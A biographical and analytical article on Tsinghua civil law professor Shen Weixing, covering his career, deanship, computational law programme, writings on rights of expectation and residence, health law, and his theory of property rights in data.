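# Shen Weixing: Chinese civil law scholar, former dean of Tsinghua Law School and writer on data and AI law

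## Career, deanship and public posts

Shen Weixing (申卫星; Shen is the surname) is a professor of civil law at Tsinghua University in Beijing and was dean of its law school from 2016 to 2022. Civil law here means the law of relations between private persons, including property, contract, injury and family law. He worked on civil law, especially property law, for about twenty-five years before he wrote much about technology. He now directs Tsinghua's Institute for Studies on AI and Law and takes part in the debate over a Chinese AI statute.

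Property law bears on AI because developers need data in bulk, and somebody has to settle who may hold, use and sell it, and who may exclude others from it. Article 127 of China's Civil Code, in force since January 2021, leaves the matter open, providing only that where other laws protect data and virtual property, those laws apply. Shen discussed this in his contribution to Wang, Shen and colleagues' *“新时代复合型法治人才的培养”大家谈* (2022), a set of short essays by law school heads on training lawyers who also know another field. He wrote that the legislature needed to act precisely because no such provisions existed, but the Code's drafters instead copied the sentence word for word from a 2017 statute.

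### From Jilin to Tsinghua

Shen comes from Rizhao in Shandong province and took his first two law degrees at Jilin University in the north-east. According to Tsinghua Law School's *SHEN Weixing* (2020), he taught at Jilin from July 1992 to October 2001, rising from assistant to associate professor. His doctorate is from China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing. He then spent twenty months as a postdoctoral fellow at Peking University, joined Tsinghua as an associate professor in June 2003 and became a full professor in December 2008.

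He also spent time abroad, mostly in Germany. He was at the law faculty in Cologne in 1999–2000 and at Freiburg in 2002, and was a Fulbright scholar at Harvard Law School from January to October 2009. In 2015–16 he held a fellowship from the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, which pays foreign academics to do research in Germany. He held it at Freiburg, according to *Weixing Shen*, an entry in the expert list of the International Panel on the Information Environment.

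Shen's years in Germany influenced his choice of subjects. Chinese civil lawyers took much of their vocabulary from German law, and his 2006 monograph is about a German doctrine, the right of expectation (*Anwartschaftsrecht*), which is the legally protected position of someone who has met some, but not all, of the conditions for acquiring a right.

Tsinghua Law School lists 61 of his articles, from 1991 to 2016. They deal with creditors' priority, retention of title, land registration, housing, organ donation and the doctor-patient relationship. None of the titles mentions data, software or the internet, and the same page gives his research fields as property, contract, torts, bioethics and health law. A later profile, *Weixing Shen* in Digital Law Journal, lists artificial intelligence, digital law and cyber law among his fields. Judging by the titles, he turned to technology late, at about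 the time he became dean.

### The dates of the deanship

Tsinghua University's *SHEN Weixing*, a second staff profile, dates his deanship from 2016 to 2022 without giving months. Wang Zhenmin, a constitutional lawyer, was dean before him, from July 2008 to July 2016, according to Tsinghua University. Shen was still vice dean on 4 May 2016, when he gave a guest lecture at the Capital University of Economics and Business, which Cao and Li (2016) wrote up for its law school. He was dean by 15 December, when a team from the University of New South Wales met "Dean and Professor Weixing Shen", as Huang (2016) reported in *CIBEL Roadshow in Tsinghua University School of Law*. He therefore took over between those two dates, probably not before Wang left in July.

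The end of Shen's term as dean is more certain. The criminal lawyer Zhou Guangquan was dean from July 2022 to June 2025, according to Tsinghua Law School's *ZHOU Guangquan* (2020), which the school has evidently updated since first posting it. Zhou gave the dean's address at the September 2022 opening ceremony, published in *院长专栏*, the dean's column on the school's website. The current dean is Cui Guobin, according to the school's *Current Administrators* page.

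Some outdated profiles still list Shen as dean, including *Professor Weixing Shen*, from the Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance (OxCAIGG), and Stanford Law School's *Weixing Shen*, which dates from a 2019 conference. Since July 2022 he has spoken as a professor and institute director, whatever title a programme or news report gives him.

### Computational law at Tsinghua

The school had a research centre on law and big data by 2017, when the political scientist Yu Xiaohong became its deputy director, according to Tsinghua University's *于晓虹*. In April 2018 the school introduced a new master's degree. Its students take technical courses in networks, big data and artificial intelligence alongside courses on the law of those fields, as Synced's *Law Schools Are Catching Up With AI Legaltech* (2018) reported, and the school expected graduates to safeguard national interests in information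 technology and help make policy. Synced called it a Master's in Law and Computing, while OxCAIGG, which names Shen as its coordinator, calls it the LL.M. in computational law. Alibaba announced its own law school the same month, and Renmin University was already running lectures on fintech and blockchain for its law students.

Shen directs an institute that Tsinghua's council approved on 12 December 2018. The university launched it three days later at what Tsinghua Law School (2018) called the first computational law forum in mainland China. The law school runs the institute with the computer science department, the School of Software and the School of Social Sciences. Its stated aims are to develop a legal framework for new technology and data-driven tools for the legal system.

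The guest list indicates who wanted the second of these. Zhang Shuyuan, a vice president of the Supreme People's Court, hoped that Tsinghua would act as a think tank and help build the "Smart Court", the judiciary's programme for moving its work online. A deputy procurator-general spoke about a "Smart Procuratorate". Managers from Alibaba, Huawei, Baidu and the speech-recognition company iFLYTEK sat on the panels, and Shen made the closing remarks. The school held a second forum in September 2019, according to Tsinghua Law School's news page, *Focus*.

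Shen also led two state-funded research projects, both with grant numbers from 2018. The first, under the Ministry of Science and Technology's key research programme, concerned software to assist judges. Its English title in Stanford Law School's profile uses the unclear phrase "Concerned Civil and Commercial Cases". The Chinese title shows that these are cases that attract wide public attention and cases that affect people's livelihoods. The second project was a major project of the National Social Science Fund on the legal governance of the internet economy. The profiles give the projects' titles but no results, so the grants are evidence of what the state wanted to fund and whom it trusted to lead the work. There is little public record of whether any judge used the software.

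### Why "computational law"?

Shen gave his reasons for the name "computational law" in his 2022 essay, written while he was still dean. Other Chinese law schools were setting up programmes in internet law, data law, digital law and AI law. He objected that a field named after a technology needs a new name whenever engineers produce something new, such as blockchain or cloud computing, and that each new name excludes the older subjects. He proposed naming the field after a method instead, because all these technologies rely on computation. Mathematics, chemistry, biology, linguistics and social science already had "computational" branches. The term also had a history abroad. Peter Seipel's Stockholm thesis *Computing Law* dates from 1977, and Stanford had held annual meetings on computational law since 2013.

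He went further and claimed that law is suited to computing. He compared judges who apply a code, deducing from rule to case, to symbolic AI, in which programmers write out the rules. He compared common-law judges, who reason from earlier cases, to connectionist AI, in which a neural network learns from examples. The parallel is too neat, because China has a code-based legal system, yet he expected machines to learn the law through deep learning, which is connectionist.

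The name "computational law" also poses a difficulty. *法学研究新范式* ("A new paradigm of legal research"), a 2020 article by Shen and his Tsinghua colleague Liu Yun, includes three things under it: the study of legal questions with the help of computational thinking, the statistical analysis of legal data, and research on legal technology. Only the second plainly uses computation as a method. A lawyer can study what rights a platform has in its users' data without computing anything. The three are linked largely by their subject matter, which Shen did not want to name the field after. Still, the name seems to have worked as a shared label for lawyers and engineers applying for funding together. In November 2020 a senior Education Ministry official listed computational law among the new cross-disciplinary subjects, and the China Computer Federation, the computer scientists' professional body, set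 up a branch for it.

The name reflects a view of legal education that Shen held long before he was dean. In a 2008 article he called for Chinese law teaching to shift from disciplines to problems, from the analysis of norms to empirical work, and from basic doctrine to "clinical" training, in which students learn on real cases. He repeated the list in the 2022 essay, where he complained that legal scholarship had walled itself in as it grew more refined. He called the result "rice-bowl jurisprudence", a phrase borrowed from the civil lawyer Wang Liming, in which each specialist guards a patch because it provides a living. He also cited in support two speeches by Xi Jinping, who had told law teachers in 2017 that their subject mixed too little with others and was slow to respond to new problems. The programme met a demand from the political leadership as well as reflecting Shen's own convictions,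 and the essay does not show how much each mattered.

Long Weiqiu, dean of law at Beihang University, who had spoken at the 2018 launch, was less optimistic. In the same collection, he listed Tsinghua and Beihang among the schools that pair lawyers with engineering departments. Drawing on some twenty years of attempts at Beihang, he wrote that this model builds real channels between the two, but that they are hard to keep open because engineers often see little point in the exercise. The partnership, he warned, may turn out to be wishful thinking on the lawyers' side.

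### Learned societies and awards

Shen is a vice president of three national societies, for health law, legal education, and cyber and information law. He also sits on the executive council of the civil law association of the China Law Society, the official body for legal scholars. He is a vice president of the Beijing law society's property law association and has a seat in an industry alliance on AI. He rose to more senior posts in some of these bodies during his deanship. In May 2016, Cao and Li listed him as deputy secretary-general of the health law society and an ordinary council member of the civil law association.

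Shen received his main honour in 2014, before any of his work on technology, when he was among the ten winners of the seventh national award for outstanding young jurists. Tsinghua Law School also lists three earlier prizes: a 2006 research prize from the China Law Society for an article on the right of residence, a Beijing prize for his study of the right of expectation, and a prize for the best lesson plan in a competition for young university teachers.

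### How a professor reaches the legislature

Law professors in China can influence statutes in several ways, few of which leave a clear record. The most direct is to hold a seat in the national legislature, the National People's Congress. Shen's successor, Zhou Guangquan, is a vice chair of its Constitution and Law Committee and by early 2023 had taken part in lawmaking for fifteen consecutive years, according to Tsinghua Law School. Shen's Tsinghua profiles list no such office.

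Officials also consult professors who have no seat. Chen Weidong of Renmin University has taken part in all four revisions of the Criminal Procedure Law since 1996, according to *“禁止有罪推定”拟入法,有何影响?* (Wang, 2026) in the magazine *Caijing*. Before the 2012 revision, Chen raised four problems with the authorities, including confessions under torture, and the revised law required courts to exclude such confessions. When the latest draft went out for public comment in November 2026, Chen asked for more changes in the *Caijing* interview. Universities are proud of such work. Huanqiu's *十年磨一剑,这所研究院如何炼成高校服务立法的“最强大脑”?* (2025), a promotional piece about a law school in Chongqing, recalls a professor there who took part in three attempts to draft a civil code.

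Law professors also try to influence legislation through their writing. A professor can publish a legislative proposal, an article that argues for a new rule and often supplies its wording. A group of professors can write a scholars' draft, a complete bill without legal force, in the hope that the official drafters will borrow from it. Shen discussed one such draft in a guest lecture in May 2016, as Cao and Li describe. Civil law academics had just written it for the General Provisions, the opening part of the future Civil Code. Shen thought more discussion was needed on whether Article 1 should say that the legislature makes the law "in accordance with the Constitution". He also wanted civil lawyers to give up the term "civil act", which the old statute used alongside "civil legal act". The General Provisions of 2017 include the reference to the Constitution and drop "civil act". This doesn't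 prove that Shen influenced them, since other civil lawyers had long wanted the term gone. The same caution applies to most claims that a Chinese statute follows a particular professor's idea.

### Real rights and claims

Shen's proposals on land, and later on data, rest on the distinction between real rights and claims, which Chinese law shares with German law. A real right (物权) is a right over a thing that holds against everyone, while a claim (债权) is a right against a particular person. Suppose A agrees to sell a flat to B, then sells it to C instead and registers C as the owner. B has a claim against A, who broke the contract and owes compensation. But C now has a real right, and B ordinarily cannot get the flat from C, who never promised B anything.

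Ownership is the fullest real right. Under the Civil Code, an owner may possess, use, profit from and dispose of a thing. A usufruct is a narrower right to use and profit from something that another person owns. Usufructs are common in China because the state owns all urban land. A family that buys a flat in Beijing owns the flat but has only a fixed-term right to use the land beneath it. The state continues to own the land throughout that term, and both its ownership and the family's right are enforceable against everyone else.

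Private parties can create nearly any claim they like by agreement, but Article 116 of the Civil Code provides that only statute can establish the kinds of real right and their content. This protects outsiders from being bound by a right that two other people have invented. Anyone who wants a new real right, such as the right to live in a home somebody else owns, which Shen argued for in 2005, therefore has to persuade the legislature.

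## Property law, the Civil Code and health law

### The right of expectation

Suppose a factory buys a machine for 100,000 yuan, payable in ten equal instalments. It takes the machine on the first day, but under the contract the seller remains the owner until the last payment. Sellers like this arrangement, called retention of title, because an owner can recover the machine itself if the buyer stops paying. After paying eight instalments, or 80,000 yuan, what right does the factory have in the machine?

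Dividing all rights into real rights and claims understates the factory's position. Under that division, the factory has only a claim that the seller let it become the owner once it pays another 20,000, even though the seller cannot lawfully back out and the outcome now depends on the factory alone. German lawyers therefore recognise an intermediate right, the right of expectation, which Germany's Federal Court of Justice described as less than ownership but of the same nature. The factory can sell this right, and can claim damages from a stranger who wrecks the machine. If the seller meanwhile sells the machine to somebody else, section 161 of the German Civil Code generally makes that second sale ineffective once the factory has paid.

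When Shen began writing on retention of title, Chinese statute law had little more than a single article on it, in the Contract Law of 1999. Yu Nengbin and Hou Xianglei (2000), in *保留所有权买卖比较研究*, treated a sale with retention of title as a transfer of ownership that takes effect when the buyer meets a condition. That explains how the buyer becomes the owner, but not what right the buyer has until then. Shen's 2003 article examined the buyer's right and covered the competing views of it: a real right, a claim with some of the force of a real right, a special right combining the two, or incomplete ownership.

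His 2006 monograph discussed a much wider range of cases, including the finder of lost property, the heir of a living person and the beneficiary of an insurance policy before anything has happened to the insured. According to Yuan Ye's long critique of rights of expectation, 期待权之检讨 (2024), Shen distinguished these rights from mere hopes by following the German method, which looks at the protection the law already gives before the acquisition is complete.

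### The machine under today's rules

Chinese law now resolves much of the example without the concept. Under Article 642 of the Civil Code, a seller may take the goods back if the buyer misses a payment and ignores a reminder. Before the Code, the seller had to bring an ordinary lawsuit to do so, according to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons' blog, *China Law Insight*. The Supreme People's Court's rules on sales, issued in 2012 and amended in 2020, bar the seller from taking the goods back once the buyer has paid 75% of the price. The seller could have taken the machine back if the factory had stopped paying at 70,000. But the factory has paid 80%, so it keeps the machine even if it misses the ninth instalment, and the seller has to sue for the money.

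Yuan objects that 74% is hardly different from 75%, but that is true of any threshold. His better point is that the numbers provide less certainty than they seem to, because the Court set the figure at 50% for people buying homes and in 2019 told judges to accept payments close to 50% as well.

The law is less clear if the seller sells the machine a second time. China has no equivalent of section 161, so much depends on who owns the machine, and Chinese lawyers disagree about that. Wang Lidong (2021), in *《民法典》第641条(所有权保留买卖)评注*, argues that the seller's "ownership" is really a security right, much like a mortgage, and that the factory has owned the machine since delivery. On that view, the second buyer bought from a non-owner and can win only under the rules that protect good-faith buyers. *论动产抵押规则在保留所有权买卖中的适用*, an article on the same provisions, argues instead that the seller's ownership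 is genuine and lets the seller recover the goods even from a bankrupt buyer. If so, the seller still had ownership to transfer, and the factory may be left with a claim for compensation. The right of expectation was meant to close this gap. Yuan agrees that the gap exists, but would close it with a rule against such sales instead of a new kind of right.

Under Article 641, a seller who has not registered the retained title cannot rely on it against third parties in good faith. This registration rule protects people who deal with the buyer, so it does not help the factory, which needs protection from the seller.

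If the seller goes bankrupt, the Court's 2013 bankruptcy rules, as amended in 2020, let the administrator who runs the failed business continue or cancel the contract. If it continues, the factory pays its last 20,000 and becomes the owner. If the administrator cancels, Article 36 allows a demand for the machine even against a buyer who has never missed a payment. The factory then loses the machine and gets a claim for its 80,000 that ranks ahead of ordinary creditors. The 75% rule appears only in the article on continued contracts. A German buyer in possession of the goods, by contrast, can insist on completing the purchase. Oddly, the Chinese factory is therefore safer if it defaults than if its seller goes bankrupt. Article 36 is also hard to reconcile with Wang Lidong's reading, because an administrator should not be able to recover a machine that the factory already owns.

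The concept has had its greatest success with land. The Court's enforcement rules let a buyer who has paid for a flat and moved in, but through no fault of their own has not yet registered as the owner, stop the seller's creditors from seizing it. Zhong Jiaer (2022), in *不动产买受人物权期待权的可执行性辨析*, writes that China modelled this rule on the German right of expectation, and argues that the buyer's own creditors should be able to seize the buyer's right, because it has a market value. As of May 2023, Yuan found the term in the reasoning of 30,878 civil cases and 21,162 enforcement cases. Academics had also applied the concept to lottery tickets, to agreements between spouses to be faithful and to users of the metaverse.

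Yuan mainly objects that the reasoning is circular. Lawyers say that the buyer deserves protection because of a right of expectation, and that the buyer has this right because the position deserves protection. He would keep the term only to describe positions that other rules already protect. His argument is persuasive about the enforcement rules, since the Court chose whom to protect on policy grounds and did not need a German concept to do so. It is less persuasive against Shen's early work, because in 2003 China had few detailed rules to describe and someone had to work out what they should be.

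### The right of residence

Suppose a widow of seventy owns a flat worth 3 million yuan but has a small pension. She can register a right of residence, which lets her live in the flat for life, and then sell the flat for, say, 2 million. The buyer pays 1 million less because of her right. The buyer may resell, but each later owner has to let her stay. This protects her better than selling the flat and renting it back, because Chinese law caps a lease at twenty years and a tenant has weaker remedies than the holder of a real right such as hers.

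Shen argued for such a right in a 2005 article. According to his later citations, the article covered the holder's family and live-in carers as well as the holder, and supported letting an elderly holder rent out part of the home for extra income. He developed the case in *从“居住有其屋”到“住有所居”* (2018), arguing that the right would help people who could not afford a home and give owners more ways to carry out their wishes.

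The legislature was already considering the idea before his 2005 article. A 2002 draft of the Property Law contained eight articles on residence and the 2005 draft had twelve, as Shen (2021) recounts in *《民法典》居住权制度的体系展开*. The drafters then deleted them all because they thought few people would use them. They believed that leases and similar rights met the need, according to Wang Liming (2019) in *论民法典物权编中居住权的若干问题*. The civil lawyer Liang Huixing had published an article against the proposal in 2005. *中国法における居住権制度の機能とその限界*, a Japanese-language study of the right, cites that article for the view that the law had little need to create it. This argument has some force within families, because children already owe support to their parents and spouses to each other. It is much weaker for a widow selling to a stranger, who owes her nothing beyond the contract.

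Huang Songyou (2006), then a vice president of the Supreme People's Court, also argued in *物权法立法中若干争议问题之我见* that the Property Law should include residence rights. The law passed in 2007 without them. In 2018 Shen called the omission a mistake of legislative policy and proposed rules on twelve matters for the Civil Code.

Articles 366 to 371 of the Code cover the right of habitation. An owner can grant the right by written contract or leave it by will. A contractual right begins only on registration, and it is free of charge unless the parties agree otherwise. The holder cannot transfer it or leave it to heirs, and can rent out the home only if the contract allows. When the legislature's staff presented the draft in August 2018, they attributed adding the right to the Party leadership's wishes on housing, and mentioned public rental homes and old people who live off the value of their property.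 None of these accounts credits Shen with the change, though he and others had argued for it longer than most.

He also thought the Code was too cautious, and in his 2021 article he tried to broaden it through interpretation. The Code grants a right of habitation in "another person's" home, which seems to exclude a widow who still owns her flat when she registers the right. Shen would let her register first and sell afterwards. He would also allow companies to hold the right and use it to house employees, and would let a holder transfer it if the owner consents. The Code does not specify who pays for repairs. Borrowing from the abandoned 2005 draft, he would have the resident pay for upkeep and the owner for major work, unless they agree otherwise.

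In a Beijing divorce case, a woman promised her former husband's parents that they could live permanently in the flat she owned, and had the promise notarised. After quarrels, she told them to leave. The court rejected the parents' claim to a right of residence because nobody had registered it, as the newspaper *Haixia Dushi Bao* (2024) reported in *关于居住权,你了解多少?*. In his 2021 article, Shen agrees that no real right exists before registration, but adds that the contract still gives the occupant a right to stay that holds against the owner who made it. On his view, then, the parents might have done better to rely on the promise itself.

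Early experience with the new right of residence was mixed. *《民法典》视域下居住权的养老功能与实现路径* (2022) found that older people had difficulty using the right in court to secure their housing. *居住权效力的体系化冲突与协调* (2024) raised the problem that an owner's creditors may be unable to remove a resident from a house they had counted on for repayment.

### Priority rights and the closed list

Shen first campaigned for statutory priority rights, which put certain creditors ahead of others without any agreement with the debtor. If a shipping company fails, for example, its crew's unpaid wages are paid from the ship's value before the bank's mortgage. Chang Peng'ao (2010), in *民法中的财产权竞合规范*, gives seafarers' and other workers' claims as examples of such priorities in special statutes. Shen wrote about the nature of these rights in 1997, and by 2002 was arguing that the future civil code should establish them as an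 institution. The Code gives building contractors priority for their fees, but has no general chapter on statutory priority rights.

He also wrote about the tension between private agreement and the closed list of real rights. Some of his contemporaries wanted to open the list. Liang Shangshang, in *物权法定主义* (2003), wanted to keep it for basic rights such as ownership and let parties create their own security rights. The Property Law of 2007 kept the list closed. In a 2013 article Shen called the list and the parties' freedom of will the two keys to interpreting that law. His work on the right of residence suggests how the two fit together: statute supplies the kind of right, the parties settle details such as repairs, and the details they register bind later owners. The right of expectation fits less well because no statute lists it and no register records it, which is another of Yuan's complaints.

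### The 2016 lecture

In a guest lecture on the draft General Provisions in May 2016, Shen told students that civil law should promote human development as well as protect property and economic growth. He had made the same argument in *中国民法典的品性* (2006), on the character of the future Code. According to Cao and Li, he traced the question of whether Article 1 should refer to the Constitution back to the Qi Yuling case of 2001, in which the Supreme People's Court relied on the constitutional right to education in a civil dispute, and to the quarrel that began in 2005 over whether the draft Property Law was constitutional.

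He also wanted the law to treat brain death as death, partly for the sake of organ donation and inheritance. For example, a married man might suffer brain death on Monday, his father might die on Wednesday, and the man's own heart might stop on Thursday. If the son legally died on Thursday, he inherited from his father, and his widow can share in that inheritance. If he died on Monday, his children inherit in his place, and his widow may get nothing from his father's estate. The Civil Code leaves the question open because it uses the time on the death certificate and does not define death.

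The third question was whether a juristic act, such as a contract or a will, has to be lawful by definition. Under the 1986 statute, it did. A contract to sell a kidney is unlawful, so it was not a juristic act even if both parties intended it to bind them, and the statute needed another term, "civil act", to cover it. Shen had questioned this definition since 1995 and wanted to drop the extra term. If lawfulness is instead a condition for validity, the kidney contract is a void juristic act and "civil act" is unnecessary. The 2017 General Provisions took this approach, defining a juristic act by the parties' expression of intention.

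### Health law

Brain death connects Shen's civil law scholarship to his work on medicine. In 2005 he published an article with Wang Qi on the principles for a law on organ donation and transplantation, and edited a book on Chinese health law with the American scholar Scott Burris. In 2012 he returned to the shortage of donors in *Caijing* magazine. The Civil Code now lets adults decide for themselves whether to donate organs and bans organ sales. If a person dies without ever having refused to donate, their spouse, adult children and parents can jointly consent to donation.

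Shen argued in 2010 that the main difficulty in legislating on mental health was compulsory treatment and the protection of patients. A family may want to hospitalize a relative who refuses to go. The Mental Health Law of 2012 makes admission voluntary in principle, with exceptions for people with severe illness who have harmed themselves or others or are likely to. In 2015 he linked repairing doctor-patient relations, which had become a public problem in China, to passing a general health statute. China adopted one in 2019.

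Shen wrote about the last two statutes before they passed, but officials and other scholars were already working on both. His Tsinghua Law School profile lists these writings and a university-funded project on organ donation, but no role in drafting health legislation. Its list of publications stops in 2017, so the profile might omit work on the 2019 law.

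## Who holds rights in data

Ownership of physical things assumes that two people cannot have full use of the same thing at once. While one farmer ploughs a field, nobody else can plough it. But ten firms can analyse copies of the same sales records at the same time without degrading the records. Anyone who proposes property rights in data therefore has to explain what the holder may stop others from doing, and why.

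Several parties also help to make the data. Chinese lawyers call the person or firm whose activity gives rise to data the "data source", and whoever collects, stores or analyses it the "data processor". A record of a shopper's clicks, for example, depends on both the shopper and the platform that records them.

Since Article 127 of the Civil Code leaves rights in data to other laws, Chinese courts have mostly relied on the law of unfair competition. In a case between the social network Sina Weibo and the networking app Maimai, the court found harm to Weibo's "competitive interests". A Shenzhen court called bus-tracking data that a rival had scraped "intangible property", as Xiong Bingwan and He Juan (2023) note in *数据确权*. Such rulings decide who acted wrongly in a particular business dispute, but not whether a bank can accept a dataset as security for a loan.

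### Ownership for the source, usufruct for the processor

Shen gave his first full account of who holds rights in data in *论数据用益权* ("On data usufruct"), an article published in late 2020. He proposed that the source of the data own it and that the processor hold a usufruct, a right to use and profit from the same data. Liu Wenjie (2023), in *数据产权的法律表达*, lists the article as the usufruct model of data property, alongside models that give firms a limited right to exclude others.

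Under the proposal, a firm's usufruct would be a real right, so it would protect the firm against an outsider who copied its database without making the firm the data's owner. The firm would lack that protection if users owned everything and it had only their contractual permission. If platforms instead owned outright whatever they collected, users would have little beyond privacy law.

Shen (2023), in *Data Property Rights*, took China's land reforms as his model. In the cities, developers could trade and mortgage rights to use land that the state still owned. In the countryside, the village collective owns the fields, and a household with a contractual right to farm them can now keep that right while a farming company works the land. China thus created a market in land rights without selling the land. In Shen's data market, the source would likewise keep ownership of the data while the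 usufruct is traded.

The comparison with land is imperfect because a plot in Beijing has a single, known owner, while a platform's dataset may have a hundred million sources. The holder of a land-use right also keeps the owner off the plot, but a user and a platform can both use the same browsing history. Shen later rebuilt his theory around shared use, but the number of owners remained a problem.

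### The Twenty Data Measures

In December 2022 the Party leadership and the State Council issued the Twenty Data Measures, a policy document on data as an economic resource. It lists three rights: to hold data resources, to process and use data, and to market data products. Its seventh point also provides for protecting data sources, including their interest in obtaining data they helped to generate or having it copied and transferred. The drafters avoided the word "ownership", and Wang Liming (2023), in *数据何以确权*, thinks they were right to, because a data processor cannot exclude everyone else the way a landowner can.

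In his 2023 article, Shen set out to turn this policy language into legal rights. He kept the split between ownership and usufruct as the foundation and treated the three rights as forms the usufruct takes at successive stages. A firm that gathers records has a right to hold them, a firm that cleans and analyses them has a right to process and use them, and a firm that sells the result has a right to market it. This fitted each policy term into a structure civil lawyers know and restored the owner, whom the drafters had left out.

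Other scholars objected to the policy's wording. Wang Liming pointed out that newer tools can analyse raw data directly, so "processing" is not a precondition for use, and that the right to market covered only products. Shi Jianzhong (2025) asked in *数据分层确权的法理构造* what the legal basis for selling plain data would be if so. The National Data Administration, the government's data agency, removed much of the difficulty in March 2025 by shortening the names of the rights and defining them more broadly.

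| Name in 2022 | Name in 2025 | What the holder may do |
|---|---|---|
| Right to hold data resources | Right to hold data | Keep lawfully obtained data, or have someone else keep it, and guard it against theft, leaks and tampering |
| Right to process and use data | Right to use data | Analyse or combine data to improve the business or create new data, generally without supplying the original data to outsiders |
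| Right to market data products | Right to market data | Supply data to outsiders by sale or licence, invest it in a company or pledge it as security |

Unlike Shen's 2023 article, these definitions do not tie each right to a stage of production. Shen (2025) accordingly described the rights differently in *论数据来源者与数据处理者的权利义务关系*, an article on data sources and processors in Global Law Review. He wrote that land rights derive from one another, from the collective to the household to the farming company, while the three data rights exist side by side and parties can combine them as they need.

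Property law protects third parties by limiting real rights to a closed list, each with fixed powers. Shen argues that data needs this protection less, because if a firm sells an unusual subset of its rights in one copy, people who hold other copies can carry on as before. He still wants the law to fix the content of each of the three rights. His argument works for holders of other copies, but anyone who buys the affected copy still has to find out what the seller was entitled to sell.

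### Sources and processors in the 2025 article

Shen separates data from information, as one separates a book from the work printed in it. Personal information law protects what the data reveals about someone, while property law, in his scheme, rewards the people who helped produce the data. A data source must therefore do something that produces data, such as writing a review, running a shop on a platform or wearing a smartwatch. A pedestrian who just walks past a mapping car's camera is not a data source, although privacy law may protect them.

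Shen argues that a processor acquires property in data only if it decides for itself why and how to process the data, so a contractor that follows a client's instructions acquires none. He also excludes public bodies that collect data under their legal powers, because the people concerned have not agreed to create data together with the state.

The source's main right is over the data itself (对数权) and includes holding, using, profiting from and disposing of that data. Like a real right, it holds against third parties, and Shen describes it as approaching ownership. It covers content that the source created, such as reviews and photographs, and operating data, such as search histories and location records, but not data that the processor derives through analysis. Data that has only been lightly tidied is still covered. Here Shen borrows the idea of "readily available" data from the EU's Data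 Act of 2023, meaning data that a company can supply without disproportionate effort.

A Shanghai appeal court treated one company as the source of its own factory prices, with a right to hold data resources. It treated a second company, which had collected the prices, as a processor with a right to process and use them. Shen objects that a right to hold is too narrow for a source.

The processor usually has the data on its own servers, so the source also needs claims against the processor. Shen recognises two such claims, one to obtain a copy and one to have a copy sent to somebody else. He complains that scholars writing about sources discuss only these claims, and argues that the claims must be based on a property right, just as an owner can demand a bicycle back because they own it. This argument is not persuasive, because statutes often create claims without any underlying property.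 A Chinese patient, for example, can demand a copy of hospital records without owning them. A better reason for the property right is that it lets the source license the data and sue a stranger who takes it.

When the source and the processor both have rights in operating data, under Shen's approach they hold it in parallel. Each can exclude outsiders but not the other holder. This differs from property law's normal way of settling a conflict between rights, which is to let one defeat the other or to rank them.

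Shen would apply the detailed rules in Article 861 of the Civil Code to data. The article covers technical secrets that one party develops for another or that both develop together. If the parties have not agreed on who gets what, each may use the secret, grant ordinary licences and keep the income. Neither may sell it outright or grant an exclusive licence without the other's consent.

Because the holders cannot exclude each other, he relies heavily on duties. The processor must help the source obtain a complete and accurate copy in a machine-readable format. It must keep the data safe and not exploit its technical advantage, for example by profiling users who have not really agreed. The source and any other processor that holds the data in parallel must not pass jointly generated data to the processor's direct competitors without a good reason or an agreement.

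### A car, its driver and two firms

Suppose Lin buys an electric car. The car records its speed, braking, location and battery temperature, and sends the log to the maker, which collects the same data from 200,000 cars. The maker licenses the logs to an analytics firm, which builds a model that predicts battery failures.

Suppose Lin drives an electric car whose maker collects a log that includes her location. Under Shen's scheme, Lin is a data source and the log is operating data, so she and the maker hold parallel rights in it. She can ask for a copy or have one sent to an independent garage. The maker can use the log to design better batteries without her permission as a co-holder, though personal information law still limits how it uses her location. If a hacker steals the log, both Lin and the maker can sue.

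The maker may give the analytics firm an ordinary licence without asking Lin. If the firm only runs calculations on the maker's instructions, it has no property rights in the data. If it decides for itself how to analyse the logs and has the rights to hold and use them, it can build its model and sell the predictions, but it cannot resell the logs. Lin has no share in the predictions because they are derived data.

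If the firm wants an exclusive licence to the raw logs, the maker would need consent from Lin and the 199,999 other drivers, by analogy with Article 861. The maker would probably put the consent in the terms of sale, where few buyers would read it. Or it could process the logs until they count as derived data and then license that data exclusively. Much therefore depends on how the law separates light tidying from derivation, and the maker controls how much processing it does.

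Lin's right to transfer the log can also conflict with her duty not to help competitors if the maker runs its own repair service, which would make the garage a direct competitor. Yet Shen supports the right to transfer data partly to stop firms from keeping it to themselves. A court could treat cheaper repairs as the "good reason" that his rule requires, but he does not settle this in his article. The EU's Data Act is clearer, since it forbids third parties to use the data to build a competing product but lets them offer competing repairs.

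### Does the driver need property?

Wang Liming would give Lin no property in the log. He proposes two layers of rights. Sources keep their rights under other laws, such as those on personal information, copyright and trade secrets, and these rights take precedence over the processor's. The processor gets the property in the assembled dataset, including the rights to hold, use, profit from and dispose of it. By his reasoning, Lin did no extra work to produce the log, since it was generated as she drove, nobody could calculate her share in a dataset of 200,000 logs, and personal information law already lets her see and copy what concerns her.

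The two scholars differ more over data that does not concern an individual. For example, a manufacturer may collect operating data from the machines it sold to a factory in order to maintain them. Wang would let the factory see, copy and correct this data, mainly through contract law, but would generally not let it require the manufacturer to transfer the data to another maintenance company. Shen would let the factory require the transfer because its production generated the data.

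Shen can answer two of Wang's objections. Nobody has to calculate shares, because under parallel holding Lin and the maker can each use the whole log. The analytics firm does not have to pay 200,000 drivers for its predictions, because drivers have no property in derived data. But Shen does not show that Lin needs property when a stronger statutory right to a copy might be enough.

Wang Nian (2025), a researcher at Shen's law school, takes that middle course in *数据来源者权利及其实现*. Wang agrees with Shen that sources and processors generate data together, but gives the processor the general property right in the collected data and the source a right of fair use, which includes access, transfer, correction and deletion. Lin could still send her log to the garage. She would mainly lose the power to license the log and to sue strangers over it, and an individual driver would rarely do either. A factory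 with valuable production data might do both, so Shen's property right is easier to justify for businesses than for the ordinary users he also wants to protect.

### One right or several?

Liu Wenjie argues that the data producer, meaning whoever invests in producing the data and makes the decisions, should get a single comprehensive right rather than separate rights, and could then let others access, copy or use the data. Separate rights, Liu argues, could be sold to different buyers, leaving one who holds the data but cannot use it and another who may use the data but has no access to it.

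Shen's scheme allows the three rights to go to different parties, but in practice the buyer of a right to use data would insist on access in the contract. Liu's own discussion of federated learning, in which a firm trains its algorithm on another firm's data without seeing it, suggests that using data without holding it can work well if the holder cooperates.

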